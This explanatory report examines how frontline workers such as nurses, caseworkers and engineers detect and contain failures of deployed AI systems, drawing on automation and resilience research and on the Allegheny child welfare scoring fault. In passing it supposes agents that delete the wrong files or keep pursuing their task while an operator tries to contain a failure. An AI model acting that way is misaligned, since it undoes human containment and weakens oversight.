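# Frontline operators and the failures of deployed AI systems: how workers catch and contain them

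## Who deals with an AI system's failures while it is in use?

A frontline operator is a person who works directly with an AI system while it is in use. Examples include a nurse who receives computer-generated warnings about patients, a caseworker who sees a risk score when deciding benefit claims, an engineer on call for a service that AI agents help to run, and a remote assistant who advises driverless vehicles. Developers test AI systems before release and can repair faults they hear about. But when a warning fails to appear or an agent deletes the wrong files, the operator is often the only person close enough to act immediately.

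Much of what operators then do is containment, which means limiting the harm from an ongoing failure before anyone has found its cause or fixed it. An engineer can contain a failure by cutting off an agent's access to a database, even though the underlying fault remains. Regulators and companies count on this work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that laws, industry guidelines and on-screen notices all call for people to monitor, review or double-check AI, but that the tools for doing so are largely missing. It is therefore unclear how much these people improve safety, and whether working with AI weakens their ability to do so.

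### Three positions

What operators can see and do depends on their place in the process. Some check each output before it takes effect. One hospital system used software to predict sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether to pass them to a physician. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, they passed on about 55%. The hospital chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency physician with 15 to 20 patients might never see the message. Operators in this position can check only the outputs they receive, so when the software produces nothing, nobody is prompted to look.

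Other operators supervise many systems at once and step in when one has a problem. A remote assistant may cover several vehicles, and a programmer may run several coding agents side by side. These operators don't see most of what the systems do, so they depend on alarms or requests for help to know where to look.

Workers outside the organisation that deployed the system also deal with its failures. A firefighter who finds a stalled robotaxi blocking the road has no account on the company's software and no say over its procedures, but still has to get the fire engine past.

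The standard scheme for human oversight covers roles that a deploying organisation assigns, so it leaves out that firefighter, who was assigned none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Checkers are in the loop, supervisors are on it, and the people over it are mostly managers rather than frontline operators. In practice, the roles also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues note that anyone who uses an AI agent is both its user and its overseer, trying to finish a job while judging whether each step is safe.

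### One failure on a hospital ward

Dealing with a failure involves five steps: noticing that something is wrong, judging what it is, containing the harm, restoring normal service, and reporting the failure to someone who can repair it. The steps overlap, and people under pressure often contain the harm before judging what went wrong. A hypothetical case illustrates what each step requires.

The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical records software of the US company Epic Systems, computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. It raises an alert above a threshold that each health system picks. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction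 Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers three Massachusetts hospitals where the model ran in the background and staff never saw its scores. The score crossed the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation in 62% of sepsis cases during the eight hours before onset. The other cases would have had no advance alert. There were also many false alarms, as about six in seven of the hospital stays that crossed the threshold involved no sepsis. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters, using thresholds they set to catch 60% of cases, and found that between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

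Suppose a 71-year-old woman is two days out from bowel surgery and the software has raised no alert. During the night shift, her nurse comes in to change a drip and notices that her hands are cold, her skin looks grey and she answers more slowly than she did at ten o'clock. Her pulse and temperature are barely abnormal. Spotting the change takes skill, but the nurse must also have seen her at ten o'clock. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analysed 22 articles on nurses' worry and concluded that knowing the patient gives nurses the baseline for everything else they observe.

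The signs themselves are informative. In *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) studied 4,581 patients, comparing eight bedside observations, including cold skin, laboured breathing and altered mental state, with a standard score that relies mainly on vital signs. Given one patient who died within 24 hours and one who did not, the observations ranked the dying patient as sicker 79% of the time, against 70% for the score. However, staff had already called an emergency team for every patient in the study, and the researchers tested their formula on the same patients they had fitted it to.

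The nurse then has to judge what the missing alert means, and a blank screen looks the same whether the patient is fine or the software has missed her. The alert may be missing because a colleague dismissed an earlier one as false and the software mutes repeats for eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's score on an hour-by-hour measure of how well it ranked patients fell from 62% to 53%, where 50% is chance. This was probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful alerts.

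The score may also be low because nobody has yet ordered the tests that would raise it. The first version of Epic's model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 53% when tested on data from before a blood culture order (Mirugwe, 2026, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*). The model had partly learned to track clinicians' own suspicion. Epic has since rebuilt it, but a nurse who knew that history would put little weight on the absence of an alert early in an illness. Judging the model's output therefore takes information about the software as well as the patient, and a few minutes to think.

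To contain the failure, the nurse calls the rapid response team, staff who come to the bedside within minutes. A doctor takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics before anyone knows why the alert never came. Above all, the nurse needs the authority to make the call. Some hospitals let nurses call simply because they are worried, even when every measurement is normal. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, counted 4,634 calls over two years at one hospital in São Paulo, of which 1,263 were based on worry alone. Of the patients in those worry-only calls, 40% went on to intensive care, compared with 50% of those in calls prompted by abnormal vital signs alone. The researchers suggest that earlier calls may have spared some patients the transfer, but the patients in worry-only calls may also have been less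 ill. Either way, about 500 of the patients the team saw because of worry alone ended up in intensive care. Nurses who are allowed to call do not always do so. Byrne and colleagues cite a study in which many nurses held back even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria.

If a mute rule hid this patient's alert, it may be hiding others, so recovery has to extend to other patients. Until someone finds out, the ward has to go into fallback operation, which means working without the AI system. Staff must check every at-risk patient by hand. This requires people who still know how to screen without the software, and spare staff, which a night shift may not have. The nurse cannot order fallback operation alone, because it changes everyone's workload.

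Finally, the nurse has to report the failure, which means writing down when the patient deteriorated and what the screen displayed, then finding whoever looks after the software. This step is the easiest to skip because the patient is safe, the shift is nearly over, and it may not occur to anyone that an alert that never appeared counts as a fault. Without a report, the hospital has a record of the nurse's good call but not of the AI's failure.

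The ward coped because of its adaptive capacity, the reserve of skill, time, staff, information and authority that lets people handle events no plan foresaw. If the nurse had had four more patients, he might not have reached her room until morning. Workers also use part of this reserve to make AI tools usable in the first place. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that when Duke University's hospital introduced a tool named Sepsis Watch, rapid response nurses did most of the work of fitting it into the hospital's routines and hierarchies, and that this work often went unseen.

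An operator's position affects how soon they notice a failure and what they can do about it. A firefighter notices a stalled robotaxi at once but may have no way to move it. A remote supervisor may be able to stop a whole fleet but be the last to learn that something is wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation reduces this reserve. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators in a control room keep an industrial process on target. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that designers may have done little to support. The main two are watching the automatic system and taking over when it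 fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

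It is also inconsistent to install a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. A person cannot repeat the computer's calculations in real time, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear how useful that check is.

Taking over is also difficult, because control skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use, and classroom teaching without practice does little to build it.

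Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, while an operator who takes over from a failing machine has to act at once on very little information. The operator also takes over when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators would lack that skill, because the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them manually, and their successors would never have had that practice.

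She concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control.

She bases her argument on other people's studies, not an experiment. Later accident records support part of it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Accident records don't show how often pilots take over successfully, because they leave out the flights on which that happened.

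### From process plants to AI

The shift from doing work to checking it happens with AI in almost the same way. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) reviewed user studies of text and code generators in which programmers spent long stretches reviewing suggestions. Some said they had trouble finding errors in generated code because they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. They lacked the mental picture that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build. Today's coding tools are far better than the early ones in those studies, but even good code does not give its reader that picture. Her point about fading knowledge also applies to AI. Fine hand control still matters when a driver takes the wheel from an automated car, but hardly at all when someone reads a machine-written letter.

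A plant operator may have seconds to act, as Friedrichsen points out in *AI and the ironies of automation*, while most office work allows a pause in which, for example, a caseworker can reread a letter before sending it. But employers who want output at superhuman speed remove that pause, because a reviewer who reads properly slows the whole process to human speed. Agents that act on their own may do harm before anyone has read anything.

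Errors are harder to see in AI systems than in an industrial plant. The computer Bainbridge described followed rules that engineers had specified, so a correct answer existed even if no operator could work it out in time. Generated text often can't be checked against a single correct answer, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Endsley argues that fluent prose also removes cues people use to decide how far to trust information, such as its source. Friedrichsen describes agents that submit plans of 50 or 100 lines for approval. The plans are nearly always sound, so the rare mistake is buried deep inside. Control rooms have displays and alarms designed to make trouble stand out, and he finds nothing comparable in the tools for supervising agents. AI systems can also change through further learning, so an operator's knowledge of their weak spots can go out of date.

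Progress since 2023 has made the first irony on Endsley's list, that AI is "still not that intelligent", outdated, but Bainbridge's argument applies even to capable machines. The better the automation, the less often anything goes wrong, and the less practice the operator has when it does. She did not foresee that operators would have to direct the machines as well as watch them. People in charge of AI agents set goals and constraints and decide which work to hand over. Friedrichsen compares this job to managing staff and says he has seen nobody trained for it.

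Her argument applies most strongly to people who only watch. She said that automation gives the operator a task that only someone still in direct control can do. The ward nurse comes close to having that control. The sepsis software took over a calculation, but he still spent hours caring for the patient at the bedside and came to know the patient that way. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health workers' views, reports that staff saw their expertise, their intuition and the visible cues at the bedside as their advantages over alert software. A remote supervisor of twenty machines has no such second source of information, and the nurse would lose most of his if sensors and software also took over the observing.

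## What have studies of other complex work found about how people absorb surprises?

Bainbridge's paper is mostly about what operators lose when a machine takes over their work. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that emerged in the early 2000s, study how doctors, air traffic controllers and software engineers keep complicated systems running when something happens that nobody planned for. Many of the studies come from hospitals and involve no AI, but they give an idea of which conditions let people cope with a failure and what happens when those conditions are missing.

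### Learning from work that goes well

Hospitals have traditionally managed safety by counting incidents and trying to find and remove their causes, an approach resilience engineers call Safety-I. About 10% of hospital patients worldwide suffer an adverse event, according to Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) in *Resilient Health Care*. Investigating only those cases reveals little about the other 90%, even though staff shortages and missing information probably affected many of those patients' care too. Safety-II researchers instead watch ordinary work to learn how staff deal with such problems.

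The argument for doing so is that the same behaviour can lead to success or failure, depending on the circumstances. A nurse who breaks off a task to help a colleague may save one patient and forget another's medicine. An investigator who sees only the forgotten medicine might recommend a rule against interruptions, which would also stop nurses from helping colleagues in this way.

Investigators also tend to judge staff against the written procedure, which describes work-as-imagined, or how managers and designers believe people do a job. Work-as-done is how people do it in practice. Iflaifel and colleagues explain that the further someone is from the work, the simpler and less accurate their picture of it becomes.

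*Resilient health care performance in the real world* (Braithwaite, Churruca and colleagues, 2024) recounts research by Nakajima and Kitamura that shows how far practice in Japanese hospitals can depart from safety recommendations. Concentrated potassium chloride can kill a patient who receives it too quickly, and after several deaths the hospitals received increasingly strict safety alerts. The alerts recommended keeping ampoules of the drug out of patient care areas and using prefilled syringes that fit only onto bags or bottles, which forces staff to dilute it. Yet 170 of 400 hospitals still stocked the concentrated drug in those areas. The reasons, according to interviews and committee minutes at one hospital, were that some patients need potassium urgently but can tolerate very little fluid, and that fetching the drug from the pharmacy takes time. Some staff elsewhere drew the solution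 out of the prefilled syringe into another one, which restored the original hazard. The survey measured how many hospitals departed from the recommendation, but not whether doing so saved more patients than it endangered.

Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's main theorists, lists four abilities that an organisation needs to cope with surprises. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience* (Wiig, Aase and colleagues, 2020) describes them as anticipating (knowing what to expect), monitoring (knowing what to look for), responding (knowing what to do) and learning (knowing what has happened and drawing lessons from it).

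Staff at a Vancouver emergency department used all four during a riot in 2011, another case in Braithwaite and colleagues' collection. The riot followed the city's ice hockey team losing the Stanley Cup. More than a hundred injured people arrived over four hours, about twice the normal rate. Staff had learned from earlier riots and had trained for future ones. Some followed the news on television, and off-duty colleagues came in to help. Early on, staff finished the work already in progress. Nurses then set up a station outside to wash off tear gas and a second triage point in the courtyard for minor injuries.

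Hollnagel stresses that the four abilities depend on one another. If nobody had followed the news, the department would have had less time to clear space. Braithwaite and colleagues doubt that the department could have responded as well to an earthquake, which might have damaged equipment and injured the off-duty staff.

### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University and a founder of the field, has tried to explain why some organisations stretch in this way while others collapse. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch beyond those limits when a surprise arrives. This differs from robustness, the ability to withstand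 a wider range of disturbances that designers have planned for.

The theory starts from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Woods derives ten statements from them. Three concern a single unit, which can be a person, a team or a whole organisation:

1. Every unit can adapt only so far, because its staff, time and equipment are finite.
2. Events beyond that limit will happen sooner or later, because the world keeps changing and no plan describes it completely.
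3. A unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity as it nears the limit.

People and teams can absorb surprises only until they reach saturation, the point at which demands use up their capacity to respond. Woods measures the risk of saturation by comparing the capacity they have left with what they will need for current and upcoming demands. A team can therefore be coping well and still be at high risk if it is using nearly all its capacity.

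Three more statements concern groups of units. No unit can hold enough reserve for every surprise, so a unit near saturation needs help from others. Neighbouring units can add to its capacity by sending staff or reduce it by sending more work, depending on the pressures they face themselves.

Researchers happened to be studying a home-care team in Stockholm in 2012 when a blizzard made it hard to reach the team's 48 palliative patients. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, the staff met and quickly agreed to postpone non-essential tasks. Nurses reorganised their own rounds, drove in pairs to get through the snow, and relied on patients' relatives for information and support. The team gained capacity by skipping breaks, working longer hours and doing less paperwork, which a team can manage for a few days but not all winter.

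The last four statements explain why people misjudge how much reserve they have. Working well under normal conditions and working well near saturation are different abilities, and improving one can weaken the other. Each unit sees events from its own position, which never gives a complete view. People can correct for this by comparing their view with others', but they will still often misjudge what they and others can handle, so they have to keep revising those estimates.

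Woods thinks people usually err towards overconfidence. Frontline workers anticipate trouble and fill gaps, so their managers see a system that works and may not notice the effort behind it. When managers are pressed to produce more, they can cut the staff or time this effort requires.

Woods calls the statements "proto-theorems", and they are not mathematical theorems. Hardly anyone would dispute that resources are finite, but evidence could contradict the claims that performance tends to collapse suddenly near the limit and that organisations tend to overestimate their reserve.

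### Three ways to break down

In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three patterns of failure and illustrate them with examples from firefighting and crisis management. The same patterns occur in railways, hospitals and spaceflight.

People can fall behind events when problems cascade, as each response uses up some capacity and eventually the responses come too late. Woods and Branlat call this decompensation. The Fyra, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels, entered service in December 2012 despite technical failures during trials. The companies involved added a helpdesk for drivers, extra platform staff and more track capacity, but they were too slow to find and agree on repairs as disruption grew. In January 2013 one train lost a base plate because of ice, and all the trains left service less than six weeks after they had entered it. The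 older service on the route had already ended, so passengers had no ready alternative.

Groups can also work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally but making the whole situation worse. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how this happens in full hospitals. Staff on one unit may claim that a free bed is still being cleaned, to delay the next admission. A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care after they are fit to move, to save the bed for someone due for surgery. Such tricks help one unit or one patient but keep the hospital full.

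The third pattern is to rely on outdated methods. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven, after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it. Woods cites the accident as a case in which people under schedule pressure discounted evidence that they were operating well outside safe limits.

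He pairs each pattern with a skill that reduces the risk: anticipating bottlenecks, coordinating across roles and levels, and revising methods before a failure forces the change.

### Hospitals without spare beds

In "Going solid", Cook and Rasmussen argue that a hospital with every bed full behaves much like a steam boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but when it fills with water, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control. The title is nuclear power slang for this change.

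In one case, a nurse near the end of an operation called the recovery room to say that the patient was on the way, but the room was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed held a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. This delay held up the operating theatre. The hospital stayed like this for about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. In another case, staff cancelled an operation after the patient was already under anaesthetic, because the intensive care bed they had counted on did not become free.

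Hospital units normally have some independence and slack, so a problem in one has little effect elsewhere. Cook and Rasmussen argue that modern management and information systems have removed much of this slack to increase efficiency. A full hospital also spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so it can be better off financially when it is hardest to run safely.

Later work uses Rasmussen's model, in which pressure to save money and effort pushes an organisation towards the point at which accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where that point is until an accident reveals it. Staff therefore keep a safety margin, but each time they cross it without harm, the margin can shift a little closer to that point.

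New technology does not necessarily relieve the pressure. Cook and Rasmussen quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity". If a new tool makes the work easier or safer, the organisation uses the gain to do more work and ends up just as close to its limits.

Technology can also limit how staff can respond, and Cook and Rasmussen mention bar-coded medication as an example. Nurses scan the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software checks that the two match. This can prevent mix-ups, but it makes the nurse's work depend on the scanner, the label and the electronic order. If a wristband won't scan during an emergency, the nurse has to either accept a delay or work around the system.

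"Going solid" relies on a model and cases that clinicians contributed, so it cannot establish how often full hospitals harm patients. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) tested a similar idea in *Stress on the Ward*, using the discharge records of 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia, at 83 German hospitals. For each patient, they calculated how full the department had been during the first seven days after admission.

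They expected rising occupancy to make little difference at first, because hospitals have several buffers. Departments plan for spare beds, managers can call in extra staff or postpone operations, and doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. Once these buffers run out, staff have to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes.

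The data fitted this account. Occupancy had no discernible effect on deaths up to about 92.5%, but above that level deaths rose quickly. Kuntz and colleagues attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or about one in 55, to high occupancy. That average understates the danger to the 17% of patients who had experienced occupancy above the threshold, among whom it accounted for one death in seven.

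The threshold at 92.5% occupancy also affects what managers should do. Moving patients from a hospital that is 97% full to one of the same size that is 80% full makes the first safer and leaves the second about as safe as before. If risk rose steadily with occupancy, the transfer would only shift risk from one hospital to the other. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths due to high occupancy. They also estimated that calling in extra staff only at peak times would cost 43% less than employing extra staff permanently, for the same reduction in deaths.

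This is the strongest quantitative support for Woods's claim about sudden collapse, but it is observational. Doctors in a busy department may send healthier patients home early, which leaves a sicker group behind and raises the death rate even if care is no worse. Kuntz and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no such adjustment is certain to remove the whole effect. Discharge records also don't show whether staff cut corners or felt stressed, so that part of the explanation rests on other research. Kuntz and colleagues acknowledge that the results of earlier studies were inconsistent. One study at a US hospital found no significant effect of bed occupancy on deaths, and they attribute this to methods that could not detect a threshold.

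### How workers keep something in reserve

Other studies look at what people do before they reach the limit. Furniss, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Unintentional non-adherence*, draw on earlier research in a cancer day-care unit, where nurses programmed infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. The nurses had organised their work to perform better and reduce the risk of errors, using methods that no one had written into a procedure.

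Furniss and colleagues sort such habits into seven types and apply the types to patients who take medicine at home. People create reminders, keep similar-looking items apart, check that they have everything before they start, and store spare supplies where they might need them. They also leave signs of unfinished tasks in view, such as an empty packet that reminds them to order more. A phone alarm is probably a better reminder than a favourite television programme, because the alarm can name the medicine and keep ringing until the person has taken it, while the programme works only on days when the person watches it. Furniss and colleagues give no figures on how many errors these habits prevent, and they call for research on how well each one works.

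Software companies also have a limited reserve, which is the attention of their experienced engineers. The SNAFUcatchers Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, has studied how engineers handle outages and published its STELLA report in 2017. *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook and Allspaw, 2021) summarises a later case study from a member company where each development team had its own engineer on call. This arrangement failed when a series of complex, overlapping incidents hit several systems, and the engineers who responded began to burn out.

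Eight experienced engineers and managers then set up a support group on their own initiative. One of them was on call each week, and anyone in the company could summon that person to a severe or long-running incident. Some incidents ended sooner as a result. The engineers who responded first were less anxious because they knew help would come, and other senior staff no longer stopped their own work for every serious incident.

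Engineers in the middle of an incident often called the group for help late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or overconfident. One member therefore wrote a program that paged the support engineer automatically once an incident reached a certain length or severity. Those on call were meant to join only occasionally, but most followed every incident so they could step in quickly. Some members left, which put more work on the rest, until the company began to offer training, money and credit towards promotion.

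These results come from a single company, and the article gives no figures for how much faster the incidents ended. The arrangement works best for incidents that last from minutes to hours, since a failure that does its damage in seconds is over before anyone can join. The group also gets little practice if incidents are very rare, and it becomes overloaded too if they are constant.

### How strong is the evidence?

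Critics including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, say that resilience is hard to measure and that the field exaggerates how much it differs from older safety practice.

The complaint about measurement is largely justified. Of the 36 studies of resilience in health care that Iflaifel and colleagues reviewed, 29 used only qualitative methods and seven also used quantitative ones. The studies relied mainly on interviews and observation, and the reviewers found no agreement on the best method. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Wiig and colleagues note that some define resilience as a return to normal after a disruption, while others include a lasting change to a new way of working.

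The way researchers choose their cases is also a problem. Braithwaite and colleagues selected eight cases because they illustrated resilient performance. Researchers can learn from such cases how people succeed, but not how often the same improvisation fails. If researchers call a team resilient because things turned out well, they can't then use its resilience to explain the outcome.

Woods says the key evidence comes from comparing cases in which people built up extra capacity with cases in which they exhausted it, and he cites a book on military history that pairs such cases. He also proposes measuring how much capacity a unit has left, which researchers can do before anyone knows the outcome. Bed occupancy in the German study is a rough version of this measure, but skill, attention and authority are much harder to measure.

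Evidence also supports the complaint that the contrast is exaggerated. Traditional error prevention has worked well in places. Kuntz and colleagues cite studies in which computerised prescribing cut medication errors by 81% and checklists reduced surgical complications at a Dutch hospital from 27.3% to 16.7%. Defenders of Safety-II reply that they want to add to the older approach, not replace it. Iflaifel and colleagues call the two complementary and say that health workers often use both. If so, the dispute is mainly about how much effort to put into each.

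There is little evidence so far that learning from success makes patients safer. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, found 22 articles describing 16 tools for doing this, such as forms on which staff report a colleague's excellent work. Five of the tools had no empirical evaluation. Most studies examined whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff wellbeing, and few measured what happened to patients. Among the encouraging results, one British unit that studied its successful rescues reported that cardiac arrests fell by more than half. But at a French children's hospital, where staff were very satisfied with their scheme, none of the measured changes was statistically significant.

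Wiig and colleagues, themselves researchers in the field, warn that managers who admire how well their staff adapt may come to expect it, and leave nurses and doctors to make up for poor design or too few resources.

The research provides good evidence that people adapt constantly, reasonable evidence that their capacity to adapt can run out suddenly, and much less evidence that an organisation can increase this capacity on purpose.

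### What this predicts for AI

If these findings carry over to AI, operators should be catching and containing many failures that never appear in incident records, because people tend to report harm more readily than harm they prevented. Their methods should also differ from the official description of human review, especially where following the procedure makes the job hard to do, as it did with potassium chloride.

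An operator who supervises several AI systems will probably cope well up to a certain load and then fall behind quickly, so average workload would be a poor guide to safe staffing. The greatest danger will probably come from events that affect many systems at once, such as the San Francisco blackout that stalled driverless cars, because every operator then needs help at the same time.

The law of stretched systems implies that employers will use most of the time AI saves to give each person more work. Operators would then have no more slack than before, and perhaps less practice at working without the system. Those who can quickly reach an expert and have the authority to stop the system should contain failures better than those who work alone. Automatic calls for help should also work better than leaving a busy operator to decide when to ask for it.

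AI agents may also get in their supervisors' way. Woods (2025), in a presentation on misbehaving AI agents, cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents that found automated systems can interfere with the flight crew's work. By the same logic, an agent that keeps pursuing its task while an operator tries to contain a failure could undo the operator's work or use up the time left to act.

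Operators who repair failures well are likely to make an AI system look more reliable than it is, much as workarounds have hidden faults in aviation. Managers who judge the system by its results would then see little reason to keep so many operators, and would learn how much they had depended on those operators only after cutting jobs.

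## How often do workers catch AI errors in real use?

If operators often catch failures that never reach an incident report, their catch rate should be high. The catch rate is the share of an AI system's errors that operators detect before harm occurs. Laboratory researchers can calculate it because they introduce the errors themselves. In a working hospital or welfare office, the total number of errors is usually unknown because unnoticed errors aren't logged.

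Suppose a clinic uses AI to draft letters to patients, and its staff log 40 corrections in a month. The log doesn't show whether staff caught 80% of 50 errors and missed 10, or caught 20% of 200 errors and missed 160. A drop to 20 corrections the next month would be just as hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or staff may have stopped reading so closely.

### Counting catches and errors

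Unless an organisation plants known errors, it has to estimate both how many errors the AI makes and how many of them workers catch. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors at a large US hospital system who used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctors could comment on each draft in the app, and did so for 467 of 50,123 consultations, just under 1%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left a written comment, and one wrote 151 of the comments. Dai and colleagues warn that a draft without a comment may still have contained an error, because doctors may correct errors without reporting them.

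The total number of errors is even harder to measure, because it depends on what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes and proposed 5,898 errors that seemed important. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. The 618 errors that survived were in 31% of the notes.

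Fox and colleagues then repeated the review on a sample of notes with more lenient instructions, and the share of proposed errors that survived rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one failure. A doctor's catch rate could therefore look high or low without any change in how carefully the doctor read. The strict count is probably too low, because a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors but also judged all nine rejected errors they checked to be genuine.

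### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The best evidence from real use comes from an accident that let researchers identify the errors afterwards. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced software to help call workers at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The software uses government records to estimate the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again, and displays it as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or above, the software also displays a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

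A fault made some database queries return zero instead of the true value, so workers saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high. The county eventually discovered the fault and was open about it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 reports. It excluded cases that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

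Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those with an understated score for investigation, against about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been similar. Their suspicion was usually justified. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those with an understated score, and for 15% of the rest. Workers also investigated some high-risk cases about as often as cases with a flag, even though the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

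Workers corrected the software less often when it overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The gap suggests they recognised some of the false flags, but they still investigated most of them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) adjusted its analysis for the month, the individual worker and the type of allegation. The displayed score was usually close, but it was exactly right in only 22% of the 10,946 reports examined. The flags were much less reliable and were missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried one. Workers investigated about 77% of these reports, whether or not the flag appeared.

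The 77% figure is a poor measure of how often workers catch errors, because they investigated 65% of comparable cases before the software existed. Most of the cases missing their flag also still showed a fairly high score on the screen, which alone may have prompted an investigation. And a high score does not prove that the county should investigate, since workers also have to weigh what the caller tells them and how recently someone last looked into the family.

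The fault also did not occur at random. Among cases that should have received the same high score, those with understated scores turned out to be riskier than those scored correctly. Workers may have responded to signs of danger in the case without suspecting that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score, which implies that workers had not found it. Workers limited the effects of many individual errors, but the cause remained.

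The 2022 analysis also weakened the evidence on false flags. Workers investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and fewer of those investigations led to services for the family. This pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or overlook a problem it fails to flag, without checking other available evidence. Alternatively, workers may have found it too much trouble to ask a supervisor for permission. Only 41 cases had a false flag, too few to settle the question.

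Call workers had advantages that other operators may lack. They heard the caller's account, which the software did not use. They could open the original records, where a family's history was still correct even if the software had read it as zero. Many had also decided cases before the software arrived and knew how to interpret the records without it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason to doubt it. Less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The senior workers were also far more likely to call for an investigation overall, so the groups differed in more than how they used the score. Following a score closely is also harmless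 when the score is right.

The size of a wrong score may also affect how far it misleads people. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error that turns a 9 into an 11 would then do little damage, while one that turns a 9 into a 20 could sway the decision.

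### Getting doctors to act on a warning at Duke

At Duke University's hospital, nurses using Sepsis Watch had to judge the software's warnings and then persuade someone else to act on them. The pilot began on 5 November 2018, when rapid response nurses started reviewing the tool's output for the emergency department, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*.

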